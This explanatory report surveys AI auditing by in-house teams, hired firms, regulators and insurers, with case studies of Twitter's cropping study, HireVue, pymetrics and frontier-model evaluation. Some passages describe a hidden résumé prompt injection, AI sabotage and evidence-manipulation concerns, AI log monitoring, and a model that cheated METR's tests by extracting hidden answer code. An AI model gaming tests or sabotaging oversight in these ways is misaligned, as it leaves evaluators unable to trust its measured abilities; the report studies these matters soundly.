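# AI audits by companies, outside firms, regulators and insurers: how independent they are and whether they change behaviour

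## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor reports a conclusion to someone who relies on it, such as a board of directors, a customer or a regulator. Companies audit their own systems and hire outside firms to audit them, and some laws now require audits. In 2021, for example, New York City passed a law barring employers from using AI systems in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor had checked them for bias within the previous year (Mökander, *Auditing of AI*, 2023).

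The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it meant the official examination of spoken accounts. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors issue audited statements to investors. Safety auditing, which grew out of factory conditions in 19th-century Britain, checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Social scientists also use "audit" to mean a field experiment that tests for discrimination. In a 2004 study described by Mökander, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

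AI auditing inherited conflicting purposes from financial auditing and discrimination research. According to the accounting scholar Michael Power, the main function of a financial audit is to produce comfort, whereas a discrimination researcher audits to expose a wrong. Both kinds of work are now called AI audits, so readers need to know which kind is being discussed.

### The parts of an audit

ISO, the international body for technical standards, revised its general guide to auditing in May 2026. ISO (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria.

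Suppose a software company sells a program that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and a retailer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The object of the audit is the program. One criterion might be that men and women with the same qualifications get scores within two points of each other. The evidence might include test résumés, score logs and interviews with engineers. The auditor might conclude that the program meets the criterion for office jobs but fails it for warehouse jobs. The reader is the retailer, who has to decide whether to keep using the program.

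*Auditing large language models* (2023) counts communicating the results to relevant stakeholders as part of an audit, whereas ISO's definition does not mention who receives them. This matters because a check whose result never leaves the engineering department may well improve the product, but the retailer and the applicants cannot rely on it.

The criteria matter just as much, and AI auditors often lack agreed ones. Farley and Lansang (2025) point out in *AI Auditing* that without an outside standard, a company can pick one its system already meets and announce that the system passed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that the most capable general-purpose models have no criteria that are both universally accepted and detailed enough to audit against.

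People often use "audit" for three neighbouring activities.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give the hiring tool a thousand pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, then measure the average gap in score. That gap becomes a finding only when someone compares it with a criterion, and it does not show whether the retailer is running the version the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" more broadly, to any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it, while Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, count evaluations as audits. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates the measurement from the judgement.

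Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. For example, a red team might hide white text in a résumé telling the model to give it full marks. Brundage and colleagues liken red-teaming to penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together instead of working through a list of requirements. An auditor can use what a red team finds, but if it finds nothing, the auditor cannot tell from that alone whether the system is sound or the attackers were unskilled.

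Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard. It normally rests on an audit, but it gives only the auditor's conclusion, not the reasoning. AI products are hard to certify because they keep changing. If the software company certifies its hiring tool in January and replaces the underlying model in March, the certificate no longer describes the current product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the version and conditions it covers and to lapse when these change materially.

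### Model, deployed system, organisation

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) divides auditing into model audits, application audits and governance audits. In the hiring example, a model audit would examine the scoring model, an application audit would examine the tool as the retailer uses it, and a governance audit would examine the companies that build and run the tool.

An auditor tests the model by varying the input and checking how the score changes. This is almost the same method that Bertrand and Mullainathan used to test employers. The test costs little to repeat, and its result is relevant to every customer of the software company.

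An audit of the model alone can still miss how its use affects applicants. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to a retailer that uses the model to score applicants. When an interview requires a score of 60, 200 women (50%) and 330 men (55%) get one. The retailer then raises the cutoff to 80, and only 40 women (10%) and 120 men (20%) get interviews. Women now advance at half the rate of men, although the model hasn't changed. Only an audit of the deployed system, with the retailer's own settings and applicants, would detect this.

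Faults can also enter through the data a system receives. Mökander repeats a story from the writer Cathy O'Neil about a woman with a competitive CV who could not get a job. A data-gathering program had added another person's alleged criminal offence to her file because they shared a name and a postcode. An auditor who tested only the scoring model, using accurate CVs, would probably have passed it.

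An audit of the organisation looks for the causes of problems. It covers who chose the training data, who can stop a release, whether anyone reruns the bias test after an update, and where complaints go. This level matters especially for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to check one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. They found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments still dealt mostly with models and seldom with how a company manages risk.

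Organisational audits have the opposite weakness, since a company can keep excellent records of its procedures and still sell a biased tool. Mökander therefore argues for including tests of inputs and outputs in the wider review of the company. This seems right, because in the hiring example each level of audit catches something that the others miss.

### Four kinds of auditor

Four kinds of auditor could examine the same AI tool: the software company's own staff, an outside firm the company hires, a regulator, or an insurer deciding whether to cover the company against claims. These auditors differ more in their powers than in their methods.

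| Auditor | Who starts the audit | Who pays | What the auditor can demand to see | Who reads the report | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Management or the board | The company, through salaries | Potentially everything, but only as far as management allows | Management; it should also go to the board | The company decides whether to repair, delay or carry on |
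| Outside firm | The company, by choice or because a law orders an audit | Usually the company | What the contract grants, plus anything the law adds | The company, and those to whom it shows the report or must show it | The company decides, unless a law, a customer or a certificate forces its hand |
| Regulator | The regulator | The public budget, sometimes with industry fees | What its legal powers cover | The regulator; in some cases courts and the public | Orders or penalties, where the law provides them |
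| Insurer | The insurer, when a company applies for cover | The insurer, which can recover the cost through the premium | What it makes a condition of cover; the applicant can walk away | The insurer's underwriters, who set price and terms | A higher price, exclusions from cover, or refusal |

Outside firms carry out commissioned audits, which a company chooses to have, and statutory audits, which a law requires. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) makes the same distinction between statutory and voluntary audits. In both cases, the company commonly chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model.

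A company can also decline an audit if it is voluntary. O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, has said that when she loses work, this is usually why. Farley and Lansang quote her as saying that lawyers tell her that if she found a problem the client could not fix, the client could no longer plead ignorance. The public record does not show how often companies decline audits.

Insurers assess risks themselves before setting terms, and they also read audits carried out by others. Brundage and colleagues deal mainly with insurers as readers of audits. They argue that insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones without verified information about safety practices.

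Researchers and journalists also audit without the company's consent, by collecting a system's public outputs or posing as its users. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Those who audit without consent have no contract and no legal power to demand anything, and the company can shut them out. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had broken its terms of service.

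### Why "third-party" does not mean independent

Auditors and lawmakers often use the term "third-party audit", which has at least three meanings. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an organisation carries out a first-party audit on itself, an outsider with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, carries out a second-party audit, and third-party audits include both certification audits and statutory or regulatory ones. Farley and Lansang use "third-party" only for researchers who audit without being invited, and call hired firms "external". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, reviewed current policy proposals in September 2026. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* applies the term to outside organisations that assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems.

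The term "third-party auditor" covers anyone outside the company, whether or not the company pays them. It can therefore apply to a regulator with legal powers, a researcher whom the company has banned, or a contractor who hopes for more work next year. Assessors of frontier models are third parties in this sense, but Brundage and colleagues report that they depend on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

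Sources disagree about how independent an auditor must be. *AI auditing* (2024) accepts a check by a company's own employees as an audit if they are adequately separate from the team that built the system, and Mökander likewise allows for in-house auditors with operational independence. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit, on its own, too dependent to give credible assurance. Part of the disagreement is about who will read the report. Separation from the engineers keeps people from assessing their own work, which may be enough for a board that wants to know whether staff followed the company's policy. But it does little to counter pressure from an employer who wants to release the product quickly, so Brundage and colleagues' position is more convincing for a reader outside the company.

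The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two kinds. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means that the auditor reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

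An auditor can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the reverse. One who owns shares in the company selling the hiring tool may still find the bias and report it in full. Another with no shares or friends at the company may drop the finding after a hint about next year's contract, which makes the report worthless. Because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, rules on independence mostly govern what outsiders can check, such as shareholdings, fees and job moves. A clean record on these points makes honest reporting more likely but does not prove it.

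IESBA also lists circumstances that threaten the judgement of accountants who work inside companies, including a financial interest in the employer, a long association with the people who make its decisions, and the threat of dismissal over a disagreement. An in-house AI auditor with stock options could face all of these.

### Find, report, act

An audit helps an applicant only if the auditor can find the fault, the auditor will report it, and someone is required to act on it. If each of these conditions were met four times in five, independently of the others, an audit would lead to a repair only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

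An auditor needs both skill and access to find the fault. Black-box access lets an auditor see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes its weights and internal workings. Neither would have helped much in the case of the woman with another person's offence in her file unless the auditor could also see the employer's data.

What gets reported depends on how independent the auditor is and who controls publication. HireVue, which sells hiring software, released selected findings from an outside audit. Critics cited by Farley and Lansang called the result little more than a publicity exercise, since the audit had been limited to begin with.

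Whether anyone has a duty to act on an audit is a separate matter. In 2015 Amazon halted a résumé-screening system after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Farley and Lansang report no sign that the review followed an established standard or was accountable to outsiders, and the public learned of the episode from Reuters in 2018. New York's law does create a duty, since employers need the audit before they may use the tool, but CDT judges that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

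## Audits by the developer's own staff

A developer's own employees can audit an AI system months before anyone outside the company sees it. They can read the training data, question the engineers and ask for changes while changes are still easy to make. But they depend on the company for their salaries, so anyone relying on their findings needs to know whom they report to.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". In everyday use, the term covers any audit by insiders, such as an engineer's bias test of a hiring tool. In corporate governance, it means a dedicated team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board of directors, and checks whether the company manages its risks well. This second kind dates from the 1930s. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez,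 Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, publishes the Three Lines Model, which divides up a company's work on risk. According to Schuett, most listed companies use it. The first line is the teams that make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line, which may include compliance and cybersecurity staff, helps the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and takes no part in running the business.

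Suppose a frontier developer wants to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers who trained it run tests and add filters to block dangerous answers. A risk team reviews the tests and argues that the filters are too weak. Internal auditors then examine how the company handled the disagreement. They might find that the risk team got the test results only the day before the release, or that an executive overruled it without giving a reason.

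If the auditors reported to that executive, the finding might go no further. Most board members work part-time and rely on executives for information, and Schuett points out that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives know more about it, which economists call a principal-agent problem. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. The board can also replace senior executives, so it can act on a finding they dislike.

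### A procedure for auditing a product before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for internal audits, in which a team of employees checks one product before its launch. All but one of the paper's authors worked at Google. The paper illustrates the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. The auditors check each product against the consultancy's own published AI principles, such as fairness and privacy.

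The audit has five stages, and each leaves documents behind.

1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who could be harmed and how badly. A faulty photo booth seems likely only to disappoint customers, whereas a faulty screening tool could contribute to a child's death or split up a family.

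2. **Mapping.** The auditors interview the people who are building the system. This stage produces a list of those people and their roles, a map of the development process, an overview of the engineering and a report on the interviews. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and what would follow. For the photo booth, they notice that it may exclude autistic customers and people from cultures with other customs about smiling.

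3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors draw up a checklist of the documents that should exist and gather them. These include a "model card", which describes a model's purpose and its performance for different groups, and a "datasheet", which explains how someone collected the training data. The product team should have written both. If it has not, the auditors can sometimes require it to do so, or write them themselves.

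4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. They show the smile detector confusing faces, and they run the screening tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They record the results and draw up a chart that rates each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity.

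5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and finish the risk analysis. Together with the engineers, they write a plan for fixing the problems. They also compile a design history file, from which someone could later reconstruct the main decisions, and a summary report. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. It might cancel the screening tool altogether.

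The main advantage of this procedure is that it can take place before a system affects people, while outside audits tend to happen afterwards. Insiders can also examine training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. But Raji and colleagues do not say how a company should choose which products to audit, or how unequal a system's performance may be before it fails. Management can also ignore the repair plan. Because both clients are imaginary, the examples show how an audit would run but not whether it would change a real company's decision.

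### Twitter's image-cropping study

In 2018 Twitter began using an algorithm to crop photographs for previews. The algorithm scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look there first, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Before launch, Twitter tested it for bias by combining two faces in one image and recording which face the algorithm chose. It ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, and found no racial or gender bias. Twitter did not explain publicly how the test worked until October 2020, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020).

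By then users had found a problem. A researcher had posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only him. Other users then ran their own experiments. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, think the company's testers missed the bias because people used the cropping tool in ways the testers had not anticipated. The test probably also had too few trials. With 200, the margin of error is about seven percentage points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

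The company then ran a larger study. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) sorted photographs of celebrities into four groups, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which person the algorithm chose. They did this 10,000 times per pair, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point. An unbiased algorithm would have chosen each group half the time.

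| Comparison | How often the algorithm chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women over men | 58% |
| White people over Black people | 54% |
| White women over Black women | 57% |
| White men over Black men | 52% |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% |

The cause remained unclear. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suggest that light skin may have stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the photographs, but call this explanation speculative. They also checked a complaint that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 men and 100 women, it cropped away from the head at most three times per group, usually towards something such as a number on a sports shirt.

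They suggested replacing the algorithm with something that gave users more say, whatever the size of the gaps. They argued that even a perfectly balanced algorithm would take away people's control over how they appear. In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version of its phone app that showed standard-sized photographs in full. It released the change to everyone in May, along with an accurate preview for people writing a post.

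The audit may not have caused this change. Twitter had already promised in October 2020, months before it published the new results, to rely less on automatic cropping, so the public complaints probably mattered at least as much. The study did measure the bias reliably. Twitter also released the code, which let outsiders check the work, something they could not do with the 2018 test.

Two of the three researchers on the cropping study belonged to Twitter's machine learning ethics team, and the third belonged to a group that improves the company's models, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The company's account does not mention any report to the board. In November 2022 Twitter dismissed the entire ethics team during mass layoffs, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*. Gizmodo found posts from around half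 a dozen members saying they had lost their jobs. The layoffs came 18 months after the study and affected much of the company, so they are weak evidence of retaliation, but they show that management could abolish its in-house auditors whenever it wanted to.

### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit in the stricter sense of a team that reports to the board. He found that none of them seemed to have one, judging from public information.

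His first reason is that such a team could find weaknesses in how a company manages risk. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly, so they may skip a test or play down a worrying result. Developers have also promised to pause if their safety measures fall short of what a model's capabilities require. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people deciding whether the measures are adequate have a reason to decide that they are. Internal auditors could attend their meetings, interview them and read their documents.

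The board would also be better informed. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several directors had to resign after protests. Some of the directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what a board knows, though he does not claim that internal auditors would have prevented it.

Finally, he suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might believe that a model is dangerous but have a manager who threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could tell the auditors, who could inform the board without making sensitive technical details public.

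Schuett concedes three limits. Internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over the auditors, even if the auditors are formally independent. And the benefits depend on the people doing the work, few of whom know both AI and auditing. He concludes that the benefits outweigh these problems, but that society should not rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily.

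The evidence for those benefits comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger financial controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good internal auditors, so these links do not prove that the auditors caused the better results. They are also weak evidence about AI, where there is less agreement on good practice.

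Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions that Schuett leaves open. Like Mökander, they want auditors to look at the company's decision-making as well as its technology. The credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies but still suffered a major data breach in 2017 because it had not repaired known security flaws. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer on that schedule would release three models between audits. They therefore recommend quicker reviews after incidents or unexpected gains in capability.

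They favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. This keeps the most sensitive material inside the company while adding skills and credibility. They also warn against letting safety staff audit controls they helped design, unless a waiting period has passed.

### How developers review their own risk reports

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the assessment. Like Brundage and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues found little sign in December 2025 that anyone was checking how frontier developers manage risk across the whole company. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six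 AI companies have since set dates in January 2027 for board reviews under an accord with the White House.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to write Risk Reports that describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what it is doing to prevent that. Each report must also explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed.

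Two bodies above management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, have a role in this. The Trust can elect and remove some of the board's members. Both bodies must approve a report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on a "marginal risk" assessment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Such an assessment counts only the risk Anthropic adds to what already exists. Since April 2026 the Trust has also received regular briefings, and Anthropic has given it the power to request an outside review and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

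These rules resemble the three lines model in that people who do not run the company receive information about its risks. But a board that reads management's own report still needs someone to check whether the report is right. Schuett mentions that Anthropic has a team whose job is to demonstrate how its safety methods could fail. That work is valuable, but it is closer to the second line's task of challenging colleagues than to a check on the whole system.

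In 2025 Anthropic had METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, review its internal analysis of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. GovAI reports that Anthropic must get an outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and the company has removed significant parts of the report. The policy sets a high threshold for "highly capable", covering a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or would have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

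By that point AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk reports. Anthropic warns that they might also be able to manipulate the evidence. It plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Internal auditors could use these logs, but they would need a way to check the AI that analyses them.

### Access and independence

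Even with full access, in-house auditors may not recognise a problem before launch. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in its image-captioning software. After the launch, the team learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. A tester familiar with those buildings would probably have helped more than additional documents.

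Career pressure is harder to deal with. Reporting to the board protects auditors from an executive who wants to bury a finding, but only if that executive cannot cut their budget or dismiss them. It protects them less when the board itself is eager for a release. Auditors who expect a bad reaction may also soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to, and the report would not show that they had.

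Publishing audits can expose some of these failures. If Twitter had published its first cropping test in 2018, any reader who knew basic statistics could have pointed out that 200 trials were too few. Companies have good reasons to keep some findings secret, especially those that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But they can give the same reasons for hiding embarrassing findings, and an auditor on the company's payroll is in a weak position to object.

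## Audits by outside firms that the developer engages

An outside auditor is not employed by the company it examines, and it can lose other clients if it becomes known for lenient audits. But the company negotiates the terms of any audit it commissions. Brundage and colleagues found that frontier developers typically give assessors access to private information through one-off contracts, which the public rarely sees.

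### From contract to publication

The software company that sells the résumé-scoring program can ask several audit firms how they would do the work, then hire the one least likely to find problems. The firms it turns down will probably never mention that they were approached.

The company and the auditor then agree on the scope. The company might offer its best-tested model, or leave out retailers that have changed the settings. It can also write the claims that the auditor will check. BABL AI (2025), an auditing firm, gave an opinion on claims by the hiring-software company Harver about its own bias testing. The auditor's work included inspecting documents and interviewing employees. Such an opinion can be accurate and still miss a problem that the company made no claim about.

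The contract can also require the auditor to keep all findings secret, which lets the company withhold the report. It may delay the final payment until the company accepts the report, which gives the auditor a reason to write one the company will accept. Researchers have measured this kind of bias in other industries.

During testing, the auditor relies on the company for material, and the company could supply an unrepresentative sample of its models or answer questions so slowly that the auditor runs out of time. If the company knows the tests in advance, it can adjust the program to pass them.

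The company usually reads a draft of the report. It may catch factual mistakes or trade secrets, but it can also argue over the wording, and an auditor who hopes for another contract may agree to describe a serious fault as minor. The company then decides whether to publish the whole report, quote a sentence from it or keep it private. Since companies have more reason to publish good results, published audits probably show better results than audits in general.

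### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue's software scores job candidates from recorded video interviews and short games. In spring 2020 O'Neil's firm ORCAA audited one use of it, a ready-made assessment for people starting their careers. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and then ranked them. The top candidates got an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

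ORCAA likens the audit to "an extended conversation". Its staff read HireVue's documents and spoke to HireVue's own teams, one of its clients, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the software might fail them. ORCAA arranged the answers in a grid to find the most pressing concerns, and HireVue listed the steps it would take on each. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or test its models.

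ORCAA's audit of HireVue prompted a closer look at the roughly 5% of videos that HireVue was setting aside for human reviewers because they seemed to contain too little to score. The share of videos set aside differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, and the gap closed. But ORCAA gives no figures for how these candidates then scored, so it is hard to tell whether the change helped them.

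ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but said that its audit was not comprehensive. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual employers, for example to predict sales. HireVue was still studying how accents affected scores, and ORCAA relied on the company's account of which repairs it had made.

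HireVue (2021) left out these limits when it announced the result. It called the audited case "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. HireVue also inserted its own name in brackets into ORCAA's sentence, which turned a conclusion about one kind of assessment into one about "[HireVue] assessments". The same press release said that HireVue had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. HireVue had started making that change before the audit, though some readers may have credited the audit with it.

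The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) describes widespread criticism of HireVue. Anyone who wanted to check the announcement had to get the audit report from HireVue, since *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) sent readers there to download it. Brookings found that HireVue had put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement, which would make it difficult for a critic to quote the caveats missing from the announcement.

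ORCAA also favoured HireVue at the end of its report, where it called the voluntary audit evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias". The auditors had no criterion for measuring how much a company cares, and the statement is more useful to HireVue's sales staff than to job applicants.

### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

Applicants to employers that use pymetrics play a set of online games. For each job, a model compares how applicants play with how the employer's current staff play, then recommends some of the applicants. Pymetrics said that it released only models that passed the four-fifths rule, a test that US regulators use for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if white applicants have the highest rate, at 60%, at least 48% of Black applicants should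 be selected.

A team of computer scientists at Northeastern University checked this claim in summer 2020. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that they read the source code and examined eight of the files in which pymetrics staff build models, one of them blank. They also fed the software deliberately skewed data to see whether it would produce a biased model and pass it as fair, and it never did. They found that the method for filling in missing data affected demographic groups differently, though not enough to matter for the fairness tests. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

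The team published its budget and its contract with pymetrics. The company paid the university instead of the researchers, and it paid in full before it saw the findings. The researchers kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they did not tell it which tests they planned. Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, says in *Algorithm Audits* that in return he promised not to work for a competitor.

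Pymetrics had a good deal of influence over the audit. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the company's choice of groups, so they did not check, for instance, how the models treated Black women. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. The company chose the sample of recent models, and the auditors assumed it had done so honestly. It later asked them to remove from the public report a section on how it trains its models. Four of the auditors and four pymetrics employees then wrote an academic paper together, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. An outsider could reasonably object to this joint authorship, although the auditors wrote the original report alone.

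A much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), has since measured outcomes for real applicants. It used records of about four million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, obtained under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the work. Across all jobs combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

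Pooling jobs can hide discrimination, however. If software recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another, the totals are equal, but each job fails the rule. Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately and found that 10.6% of those with enough data failed it for Black applicants. These jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. About 60% of all applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers think the true extent of the problem is probably greater.

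The Northeastern team checked that pymetrics tested its models on stored data before release. Real applicants may differ from the people in that data, and some employers ask for customised models, which the audit did not cover. The audit also excluded the company's yearly re-testing of models in use, where such failures should have shown up. The team could therefore be right about how pymetrics built its models, yet a Black applicant could learn little from the audit about their chances for a particular job.

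### Audit-washing

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses a limited audit as a general endorsement. HireVue did this in a press release that presented a review of one product as a verdict on its assessments in general. Northeastern's report on pymetrics is harder to misuse because it lists what the team did not check. But a customer who hears only that pymetrics "passed an independent audit" could be misled just as badly.

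*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, says part of the problem is that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning. According to the summary in HCLTech's *AI audit-washing*, the Fund warns that a poor audit can be harmful as well as useless, because it can distract people from the damage a system does or even excuse it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) favours outside audits over internal ones, but argues that they need credible standards and that the industry cannot supply these on its own. Brookings suggests that ORCAA's work for HireVue might have counted only as a case study under a clear standard.

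Brookings also points out that the more thorough audit came from academics with other sources of funding, and the less thorough one from a firm that depends on fees. Funding is a plausible explanation for the difference, but two audits are too few to establish it. The teams also had different skills and asked different questions. ORCAA found the problem with short answers by talking to people who might be harmed, and a review of the source code alone could easily have missed it.

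### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A company can also exaggerate what an ordinary business certificate means. HireVue told ORCAA that it had met several security standards, including SOC 2, and ORCAA accepted this because cybersecurity was outside its expertise.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how a company protects its systems and the data it holds for customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add confidentiality, privacy, availability or the reliability of processing. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the company had designed suitable controls by a certain date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six months to a year.

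In a SOC 2 audit of a hiring tool, the accountant might check that employees lose access to candidates' videos promptly after leaving the company. That matters to candidates, but the accountant does not test whether the tool scores them fairly. A company can also have a SOC 2 report that lists controls that failed, so customers need to read the report to find out how the company did. Companies normally share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

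ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation handles AI. Before issuing a certificate, an outside body checks that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, considers their effects on people and corrects problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check every year.

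The standard does not set a maximum gap between men's and women's scores or specify which dangerous abilities a model must lack. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and can omit some of the standard's suggested controls if it gives reasons. The maker of the résumé program could therefore hold a valid certificate for a biased product. The certificate is still of some use to a retailer, because a company without any procedure for finding bias is unlikely to notice it.

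### Outside tests of frontier models

METR and Apollo Research assess frontier models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo, which is based in London, tests models for deception and sabotage. Both organisations' findings may appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model. Because the developer writes the card, it matters whether the evaluator can also publish separately.

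METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and with too little access for a proper evaluation. METR now publishes its own reports. Of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it carried out 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission.

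In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it had tested before release. METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

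| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

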